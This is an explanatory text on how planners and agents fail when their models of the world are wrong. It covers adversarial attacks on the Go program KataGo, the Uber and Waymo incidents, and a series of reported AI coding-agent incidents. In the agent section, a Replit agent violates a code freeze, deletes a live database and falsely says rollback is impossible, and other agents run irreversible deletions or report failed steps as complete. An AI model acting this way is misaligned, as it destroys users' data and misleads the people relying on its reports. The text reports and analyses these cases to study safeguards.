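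Wang and colleagues use a related quantity, *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible opponent can gain against a player than against perfect play. A perfect player who takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against anyone. KataGo at 4,096 visits wins fewer than 3% against the adversary, so its guaranteed win rate is at least 47 percentage points below a perfect player's.

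Neither calculation needs the perfect policy. Here a modest human player can serve as what Jin and Lee call the comparator. Tseng and colleagues build a test on this idea. A system fails if an observer who knew where it makes mistakes could get consistently much better results by handing those decisions to a person of ordinary skill. Every Go program they tested fails, because an amateur can capture the small group inside the ring in time.

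A failed attack, by contrast, doesn't put an upper bound on how often a program can be beaten. One adversary trained against the arms-race program stalled at a 4% win rate when the program used 4,096 visits, but another won 59% of games at the same setting. Progress during training is also a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Search methods that need less computation would allow more attempts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which doesn't have to train an opponent to look for settings in which a program fails.

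The win rate also doesn't measure how often rings arise when nobody is trying to make one. If one game in 10,000 is against such an adversary, and KataGo plays as well as the best policy in all the others, its average gap is only about 0.0001. Estimating that frequency requires a sample of ordinary games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did, which suggests that the natural rate is low. But the rate depends on who is playing, and once the game records were public, anyone who had studied them could create the position on purpose.

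### From lost games to costly failures

Losing a game of Go is a catastrophe only within the game. Losing by 86 points counts the same as losing by half a point, and the next game starts with an empty board. The experiments therefore show how badly a strong planner can misjudge its position, but not how much damage such a mistake would do outside Go.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for robustness. The program is far better than humans on average, attackers can only make legal moves, and normal training already includes opponents trying to win. If robustness fails even in Go, they expect it to be harder to achieve in open-ended applications. This is a reasonable inference about the difficulty of defense, but Go also gives attackers unusual advantages. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and its losses had no lasting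 consequences. An attacker who had to experiment on a working power grid would probably be noticed long before making that many attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

In many high-stakes settings, such as planning maintenance around the weather, no opponent is looking for the plan's weak points. A trained adversary's win rate would overstate the danger of normal operation in these settings, perhaps enormously. Even without an opponent, a planner's search for high scores can lead it towards options that its model overrates, as in the optimizer's curse. The win rate would be more informative about a system that faces fraudsters or hackers, who have the same incentive as the adversary.

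The method is also harder to apply where it would be most useful. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, so any capture that can happen in a real game can also happen in training. A simulator of the machine in the inspection example may leave out ruin, in which case an adversary searching the simulator cannot find it.

Outside a game, though, a system can often stop and hand over to a person. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning would be useless as a trigger for this, because they stay above 99% until it is almost too late. Activity inside the network may be a better signal. Wang and colleagues found a few groups of artificial neurons in the 26th layer whose activity differs sharply depending on whether a ring is closed. A monitor could track these neurons and alert a person, but the researchers found them by comparing positions with and without a ring, after they had already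 learned from the attack that rings were the problem.

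## Self-driving cars: the 2018 Tempe death and the 2025 San Francisco blackout

Companies that run self-driving cars rely on people to take over or give advice when the software can't handle a situation. This arrangement failed in two well-documented cases. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car killed a woman after its software failed to predict her path. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across the city, and driverless taxis stood in the road waiting for remote staff to respond.

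### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. On the evening of 18 March, it was driving itself along a test route at about 45 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. In its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's own records.

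The software first detected an object with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the goal assigned to that label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of continuing along the lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.

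| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | drives on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | drives on |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | drives on |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | drives on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths | drives on |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | drives on |
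| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | drives on |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alarm, plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path.

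Her positions alone would have given a better prediction. The NTSB's measurements put her about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she was about 10 feet further, at the edge of the lane next to the car's. That lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at the same pace she would cross it in about 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. The software recorded her partly inside the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. When this calculation became possible, at 3.9 seconds, the car was still 243 feet away, and it could have stopped in about 140 feet even within the limits Uber had set on its braking.

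### What the software assumed about pedestrians

The software did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of pedestrians away from a crossing. This is an omission of the first kind, in which an entry is missing altogether. The software could still have predicted a path across the road from her measured speed and direction if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout. But it never labelled her a pedestrian at all, and a goal for pedestrians would not have applied to an object labelled a bicycle, so adding the missing goal would probably not have saved her by itself.

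The changing labels were a sign that something was wrong. But a planner that prepared for the worst of them, as the cautious robot in Lavaland prepares for the worst candidate reward, would still have kept driving, because until 1.5 seconds before impact none of the labels came with a path into the car's lane.

People at Uber knew about the danger. The company trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The city later counted 66 people on foot along that stretch in one day, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. But the stretch's ten-year crash record contained no pedestrian injuries or deaths, so a risk estimate based only on that record would have been zero.

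### The other causes in Tempe

The software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for any emergency that called for hard braking. It gave the software time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

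By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, starting to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits at the time, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to the low 30s. Uber later allowed braking force to build up four times as fast, which would have cut the speed to the low 20s. The delay therefore made the crash worse, but most of the lost time came earlier, from the wrong predictions.

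Uber said it had introduced the delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently for no reason. That worry was reasonable, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind.

The Volvo also had a factory system that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling about as fast as the pedestrian system could handle. But a British track test at the same speed, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, also ended with no collision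 or a much slower one.

The operator was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. People are poor at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails, and Uber had made the job harder about five months before the crash by cutting the crew from two people to one. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings.

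The NTSB found that the probable cause was the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The missing goal appears only in a separate finding that Uber had not managed the risks of limitations it should have anticipated.

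This is a sensible way to divide the blame, because a test programme has to stay safe when its model of traffic leaves something out. Uber's software relied on the operator in an emergency, but the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching the road.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians having the goal of crossing anywhere. The company also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking switched on and put two people in each car again. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software labelled the woman correctly and braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because Uber had made several changes at once, the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from the new goal.

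### One dark signal and hundreds

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had staff who could advise its cars remotely. When a traffic signal is out, a Waymo car treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote employee to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The employee does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

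Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked during smaller outages. They also worked for the first hours of this one. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the blackout in answer to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or bring them back.

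Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The count includes waits in ordinary traffic, so some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

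*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), to which the city's emergency departments contributed, lists 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. Seven reports concerned blocked buses or trams, one of which lost 41 minutes. The agency believes its records miss many incidents, and acknowledges that it can't use them to fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

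The hotline that emergency services use to get stuck Waymo cars removed was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and were on hold for most of the time they spent on the line, including most of one 53-minute call. Eventually the mayor contacted the company directly.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout incident an "operational management failure" in comments reported by Fortune (2025), and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. His assessment fits Waymo's timeline. The trouble came from hundreds of cars following the same reasonable rule at once.

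### How a safe fallback fails in a fleet

When a single car stops to ask, the passenger usually has only a short wait, and the stop may prevent a crash. Waymo's rule made sense as long as answers came promptly. During the blackout, the same stop could last many minutes and block an ambulance. This seems closest to the third of the three ways in which a model can fail to cover a state, because the designers had allowed for a waiting car but had greatly underestimated the harm it could do when many cars were waiting at once.

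An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the wait for remote help can grow. Suppose 100 cars share ten remote assistants, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, so the assistants receive about five requests a minute and about five cars are stopped at any moment.

In a blackout, each car can drive for only five minutes before staff have to release it again. The staff can release ten cars a minute, so no more than 50 can be moving at once. In a fleet of 100, the other 50 stand still. If the company doubles its fleet to 200 without hiring anyone, 150 cars stand still in the road.

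| Cars | Minutes of driving between requests | Moving | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | about 95 | about 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 5 | 50 | 150 |

This is hard to predict from ordinary days. If each of 800 cars independently had a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment, eight would need it on average, and the chance of more than 20 needing it at once would be less than 1 in 10,000. A company could reasonably staff for 20. But in a power cut the cars' needs are no longer independent, because every car in the area has the same reason to ask for help.

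The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 city hearing that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real figures.

The example also leaves out traffic. A standing car blocks the cars behind it, including other Waymos that may already have their answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed this in pictures from the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. He adds that if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, the cars might have received no help at all, however many staff were available.

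Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is not a safe enough fallback for a car to count as handling its own emergencies. A car that pulled over before asking for help would still need an answer, but it would leave the road open while it waited. That would have helped the ambulance even if the queue of requests had been just as long.

Uber's effort to avoid needless braking made its cars more likely to fail to brake when necessary, while Waymo's caution at junctions made its cars more likely to stop unnecessarily. The Uber car in Tempe kept going because its software did not account for a person crossing there. Waymo's cars in San Francisco had a rule for a traffic light without power, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of lights going out at once. A rule to slow down whenever an object's label keeps changing might have saved the woman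 in Tempe. But if 800 cars followed that rule in a storm that confused all their sensors, they could block traffic across a city.

### Repairs, rules and repeat failures

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a whole district as blacked out. At the hearing, a Waymo manager said that cars notified of this "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

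In the example with 100 cars, this message would help more than hiring extra staff because it removes most of the requests, but it also removes a human check on the cars' decisions. If remote staff catch one dangerous decision in every 10,000 requests (again an invented figure), then crossing 7,000 dark signals without asking lets through 0.7 such decisions on average. That risk may well be worth taking when the alternative is a blocked ambulance, but somebody has to estimate both the danger of crossing without asking and the harm caused by waiting.

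The regulators have dealt mainly with emergency plans and communication. In May 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit operator had objected to the expansion, citing the San Francisco blackout. The staff replied in the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the cars' safe operation on public roads was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

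The DMV had approved new rules in April. According to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026), companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can issue electronic boundaries around emergency scenes. The time limit addresses the hotline failure, provided companies can meet it even on the worst day. The limit does not cover how long a car may wait for its own remote staff.

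Similar jams have happened since. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. The president of the firefighters' union described a chain reaction in which the first car in a line can't determine how to proceed and the rest stop behind it. The mayor then asked the state to set standards for extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

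In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A message about power cuts would not have helped with the crowds or the flood, because each incident had a different trigger.

In the same month, Waymo's cars also failed in the opposite way, continuing, like Uber's, when they should not have. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). One fleet can therefore be too ready to stop in some situations and too ready to continue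 in others, and making it more cautious everywhere would not fix both problems.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, published in 2022, covers harm from vehicles that work as designed. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. The Tempe and San Francisco incidents both fall under ISO 21448, because Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the crash trip and Waymo's cars waited as designed. ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard.

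It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. The two cases supply examples for three of the four categories, and the fourth is invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | One dark signal, which the car treats as a four-way stop | A person crossing where the software doesn't expect one |
| **Unknown** | A strange new sculpture beside the road, which the car correctly ignores | Hundreds of cars waiting for the same few staff |

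A developer who knows of a hazardous scenario must assess the risk and reduce it by changing the design or restricting where and when the vehicle operates. Tests must then confirm that the remaining risk is acceptable. Uber could have changed its software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, or tested only on slower roads until it had. After the crash it did both, limiting its tests to 25 mph.

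Developers can't write tests for scenarios nobody has thought of, so under the standard they should search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from any they haven't found is acceptably low. They can vary conditions at random in simulation, study the weak points of their sensors, and drive long distances in real traffic. They also have to set a target for how much evidence is enough, and it can take an enormous number of miles to show that a rare failure is rare enough. After the vehicles go on sale, developers continue the search by monitoring them on the road. Once a scenario is known, they can deal with it directly.

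Whether a hazard is "unknown" depends on whose knowledge counts. Uber's trainers knew that people sometimes cross the road away from crossings, so the scenario that killed the woman in Tempe was a known hazard, even though the software had no entry for it. The first version of the standard appeared in 2019, after the crash, but the NTSB made the same point when it called this an anticipated risk.

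The San Francisco case is less clear. Waymo had been through smaller power cuts, Smith called the conditions unusual but foreseeable, and part of the failure had happened before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times on 8 June 2025 and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, and the company acted only after a text from the mayor. Waymo may not have known how steeply requests from its cars would rise in a citywide blackout, but it had reason to know that its hotline could fail under pressure.

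Driving more miles is a poor way to discover this kind of failure. Waymo had logged over 100 million driverless miles, but miles driven on ordinary days don't show what happens when 800 cars request help in the same hour. The company could find out with a load test, sending its remote staff simulated requests at the rate expected in a blackout and measuring how long the answers take, without putting any cars or ambulances at risk.

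SFMTA asks the state for a similar rule, which would require companies to rehearse emergency plans with the city and revise them as their fleets or service areas grow. In the example with ten remote assistants, a plan that leaves 50 cars stopped in a fleet of 100 would leave 150 stopped in a fleet of 200.

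## Software agents that destroyed the data they were managing

*Software agents* are programs in which a language model issues commands to a computer, reads the results and chooses the next command. False beliefs are dangerous in these agents because they can lead to deleted files, and a deleted file can be recovered only if another copy exists. By contrast, most of the Waymo cars that stopped in the San Francisco blackout eventually drove on by themselves. Saying that an agent "believes" a folder exists means only that its commands would make sense if the folder existed. The agent's perceived model is the picture of files, databases and servers that its commands imply.

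### The folder that nobody could find

On 21 July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent issued a command to create the new folder, then moved the files. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that the agent listed the old folder, found no files there and reported that this stage was complete. Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop.

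WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's explanation. The first command, which was meant to create a new folder, failed. If the destination of a move doesn't exist, Windows treats it as a new name for the file, so the first file was renamed "anuraag_xyz project". Each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last file remained.

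If this is right, the data loss began with the second move. Listing the destination before then would have shown that the folder was missing. The agent listed the old folder instead, but this could not reveal the problem, because that folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another.

But the explanation may be wrong. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and that an AI had helped with the analysis. Commenters on Hacker News objected that a command to move many files to one missing destination stops with an error and overwrites nothing. They added that overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, and that the session's output shows no such file. The agent's statement that the folder command had "likely failed silently" was also a guess.

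The evidence is Gupta's account and a session log, which the AI Incident Database links to in *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. It supports a mismatch between what the agent assumed was on the disk and what was actually there much more strongly than any one cause.

The agent failed to recover the files and said its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it had sent the files to a place it could not read, so it could not check that they had arrived. Gupta had limited the loss by keeping the experiment in a separate test folder.

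### An out-of-date state file

A case from February 2026 is better documented because the owner published a detailed account of his mistakes. It involves Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform's perceived model is its *state file*. This file lists the resources Terraform manages and links each entry to the actual resource, according to HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state*.

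On 26 February Alexey Grigorev was using the agent Claude Code to set up a new website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he had the site share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses, according to BestHub. Claude had advised against this, according to a Tom's Hardware report in the AI Incident Database. The infrastructure tool Terraform keeps a record of what it has built in a state file, which was missing because Grigorev had changed computers. Terraform therefore treated the cloud account as empty and began building a second copy of everything. This did little harm, since Grigorev could stop the process and delete the duplicates.

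*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes a cleanup of duplicate resources in which Claude unpacked an archive and replaced the current Terraform state file with an older one that listed the live platform. Grigorev did not notice the change. When the agent ran `terraform destroy`, he let it continue because he reasoned that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created, and he thought only the duplicates would be deleted. The command deleted the live database, the network and the load balancers.

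Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy, and an entry for the live database would have exposed the error. But Grigorev was running the agent in a mode that skips requests for permission, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him. The database held two and a half years of students' work. He recovered it because AWS support found a surviving snapshot, according to a discussion copied by alt-hn (2026).

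Only Grigorev's false belief is certain, because he reports it himself. The basis for the agent's command is harder to establish. The agent might have read the old state file correctly and still run "terraform destroy" because it treated the cleanup as covering everything in the file.

### Replit and the ignored instruction

An agent can also understand a system accurately and still do something its user has forbidden. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. The agent then ran a command that wiped his live database. Hackaday (2025) quotes a later message in which the agent acknowledged breaking the written directive "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

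The freeze ruled out all changes, whatever the database contained, so the agent could have complied without knowing the contents. A read command is therefore the wrong remedy for this failure, but a technical barrier would have worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced one a few days later, an automatic separation between development and live databases, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not act (Fortune, 2025). Masad also confirmed Lemkin's report that the agent had deleted live data, but the explanation for the deletion still comes only from the agent's message.

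After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back the database and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. If he had accepted the agent's answer, the data would have been lost permanently.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which a developer instructed Claude Code to modify only a test copy of a project. The test copy contained a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. Through it, the agent deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. If that account is right, the agent was probably trying to follow the instruction, but its model of the folders left out the link. Checking each folder for links before deleting would have revealed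 that the files were outside the test copy, but repeating the instruction more firmly would not.

An agent's explanation of why it ran a command is weak evidence of the cause, though news reports often quote an agent's apology as if it revealed one. When a user asks for the reason, the language model generates a plausible account from the text of the session. That account can be useful if the session contains an error message that everyone overlooked. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) cites experiments in which models' written reasoning justified an answer without mentioning the cue that had led to it. An agent can also be wrong about facts that anyone could test, as the Replit agent was in its message about rollback.

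### When a false belief becomes expensive

The inspection example fits these agents with small changes. Suppose an agent is about to move files, and there is a 1% chance that the destination folder doesn't exist. Checking the destination first carries a penalty of 0.1 for the few seconds it takes. The penalty for losing the files permanently is 1,000. If the user has a backup, the penalty for having to restore them is 5.

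| Situation | Value of reading first | Value of moving at once | Best policy | Gap if the agent never reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | −0.1 | −10 | read first | 9.9 |
| Backup | −0.1 | −0.05 | move at once | 0 |

An agent that assigns zero probability to the folder being missing never checks before acting. Its belief is equally false in both rows, but with a backup it loses nothing on average by skipping the check, because checking every time would take more effort than the occasional repair. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a missing folder exceeds 1 in 10,000 without a backup, or 1 in 50 with one.

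The check must also happen before the irreversible step and cover the right location. Listing the old folder after the move, as Gemini CLI did, prevents nothing and lowers the value without a backup by 0.1, to −10.1. Moving one file and confirming its arrival before moving the rest would risk only that file.

People, as well as agents, misjudge whether an action can be undone. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the hosting company Railway, according to the founder's post (lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The same call deleted the backups, because they were on the same storage volume as the live data. Anyone relying on those backups would have wrongly believed that the deletion could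 be undone.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's system required no confirmation and that the agent's access credentials covered both the test system and the live one. The founder, Jer Crane, considered this setup a bigger factor than the agent's decision. The outage lasted 30 hours, and Railway's chief executive helped restore data.

By contrast, a law professor whose syllabus and notes Claude deleted in November 2026 recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Cross describes as outside the agent's reach. Vanlightly recommends setting up such protection in advance, with read-only backups, versioned data, and a log that records each operation before it happens. These measures limit the damage from an agent's false beliefs but don't make such beliefs less frequent. An agent could also ask a person before any irreversible step,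 and some formal guarantees rely on the same idea.

### How often agents notice a failed command

Kraishan measured how agents respond when a tool fails. The agents worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. In most runs, one tool call failed. The failure was either loud, where the call returned an explicit error such as a timeout, or quiet, where the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The study ran 1,920 trials across six models. A separate language model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

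| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 91.3% |

The agents reported problems in over a quarter of the trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected wrong values. If false alarms were just as common in the trials with a wrong value, the agents detected only about 44% of the wrong values. The risk of overlooking an explicit error also accumulates over a long job. An agent that meets ten such errors, with an independent 8.7% chance of overlooking each, has a 60% chance of overlooking at least one.

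Kraishan also tried adding a line to the instructions that told the agent to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. In the one pair of models that received this line, the detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues found that a short warning helped, but their models only had to accept or reject a single output, whereas Kraishan's had to notice the anomaly while carrying out a plan. Models that reason at length before acting noticed failures less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, though they changed their next action more often.

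Other work points to the same weakness. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) attributed almost all the variation in how agents handled failures to whether the failures came with an error signal. PALADIN, a 2025 training method that Kraishan reviews, raised the recovery rate for execution errors from 24% to 90%. Those errors halt or reject a call, so it is unclear how much the training would help when a call fails but appears to succeed.

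None of the six models in Kraishan's study was near the frontier by October 2026, when the paper appeared, and stronger models may notice more. The quiet failures were also harmless by design, since they changed what the agent read but left the simulated system intact. About 60% of those runs ended in the same state as a clean run, while two clean runs of the same task matched 63% of the time. The study therefore measures whether agents notice a failure after it happens, not how often they check before deleting something. To measure that, researchers would have to give agents data they could destroy and count how many deletions followed a relevant read command.

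Since instructions to check seem unreliable, some researchers have moved the check outside the language model. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that compares the result of each tool call with rules about what the call should produce. The program takes these rules from normal runs or from the tool's published specification. For Gemini CLI, one rule would be that a folder exists after the command to create it. When a result breaks a rule, the program alerts the agent and lists tools that might help. Agents with this support completed more tasks. The paper also cites a deployed system in which people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

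*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested checks that run before a command takes effect. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, an automatic checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. In tests on program code, a tool that rejected uncertain edits made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. Checking validity would not have stopped Grigorev's agent, because "terraform destroy" is a valid command and the agent ran it correctly. To catch the error, a checker would have had to compare the resources listed in the state file with the ones Grigorev meant to delete.

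## An agent that assumes the worst and asks for help

A program that checks an agent's commands can only catch errors its rules cover. Another approach is to make the planner itself more cautious. The robot in Lavaland planned for the worst of several possible rewards, and a planner can do the same with transition probabilities. It can also ask a person for help when it has too little information.

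### Planning for the worst model

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) independently worked out this idea for MDPs, and full versions of both appeared in 2005. Both papers start from the problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, which planners usually estimate from data.

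A *robust MDP* replaces the single model with a set U of models, the *uncertainty set*. The models share the same states, actions and rewards but have different transition probabilities. The planner then solves

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum over M in U of V(π, M)

Iyengar describes this as a game. The planner picks a policy, and an adversary who has seen the policy picks the model in which it does worst. In the inspection example, suppose U contains one model without ruin and one with a 1% chance of ruin. Skipping scores 0 in the first and −10 in the second, so its worst case is −10. Inspecting scores −1 in both, so the planner inspects without having to decide which model is right.

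In larger problems, the calculation stays practical if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, a condition known as *rectangularity*. The planner can then work backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP, and Nilim and El Ghaoui show that this takes only slightly more computation. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without such a condition, even finding the worst case of one given policy can be NP-hard. This means no known method is fast on every large problem of this kind.

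Rectangularity also makes the adversary stronger than it needs to be. If a company knows that exactly one of its two pumps came from a bad batch, a rectangular set must still include the case where both are bad.

### Whether the set contains the danger

A robust planner guards only against dangers that appear in at least one model in U. A common way to build U is to take a best-guess model, called the nominal model, and include every model within some distance of it. If the nominal model gives ruin a probability of zero, whether any model in U allows ruin depends on how the designer measures distance.

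One popular measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) points out that a KL set contains only distributions over outcomes the nominal model allows. If the nominal model gives ruin a probability of zero, so does every model in the set, however large the set is, and the planner skips.

Other measures avoid this by letting a model assign probability to outcomes the nominal model rules out. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) lists two such measures. One is total variation, the largest difference between two models in the probability of any event. With a total-variation limit of 0.01, the chance of ruin after skipping can be as high as 1%, so the worst case for skipping is −10 and the planner inspects.

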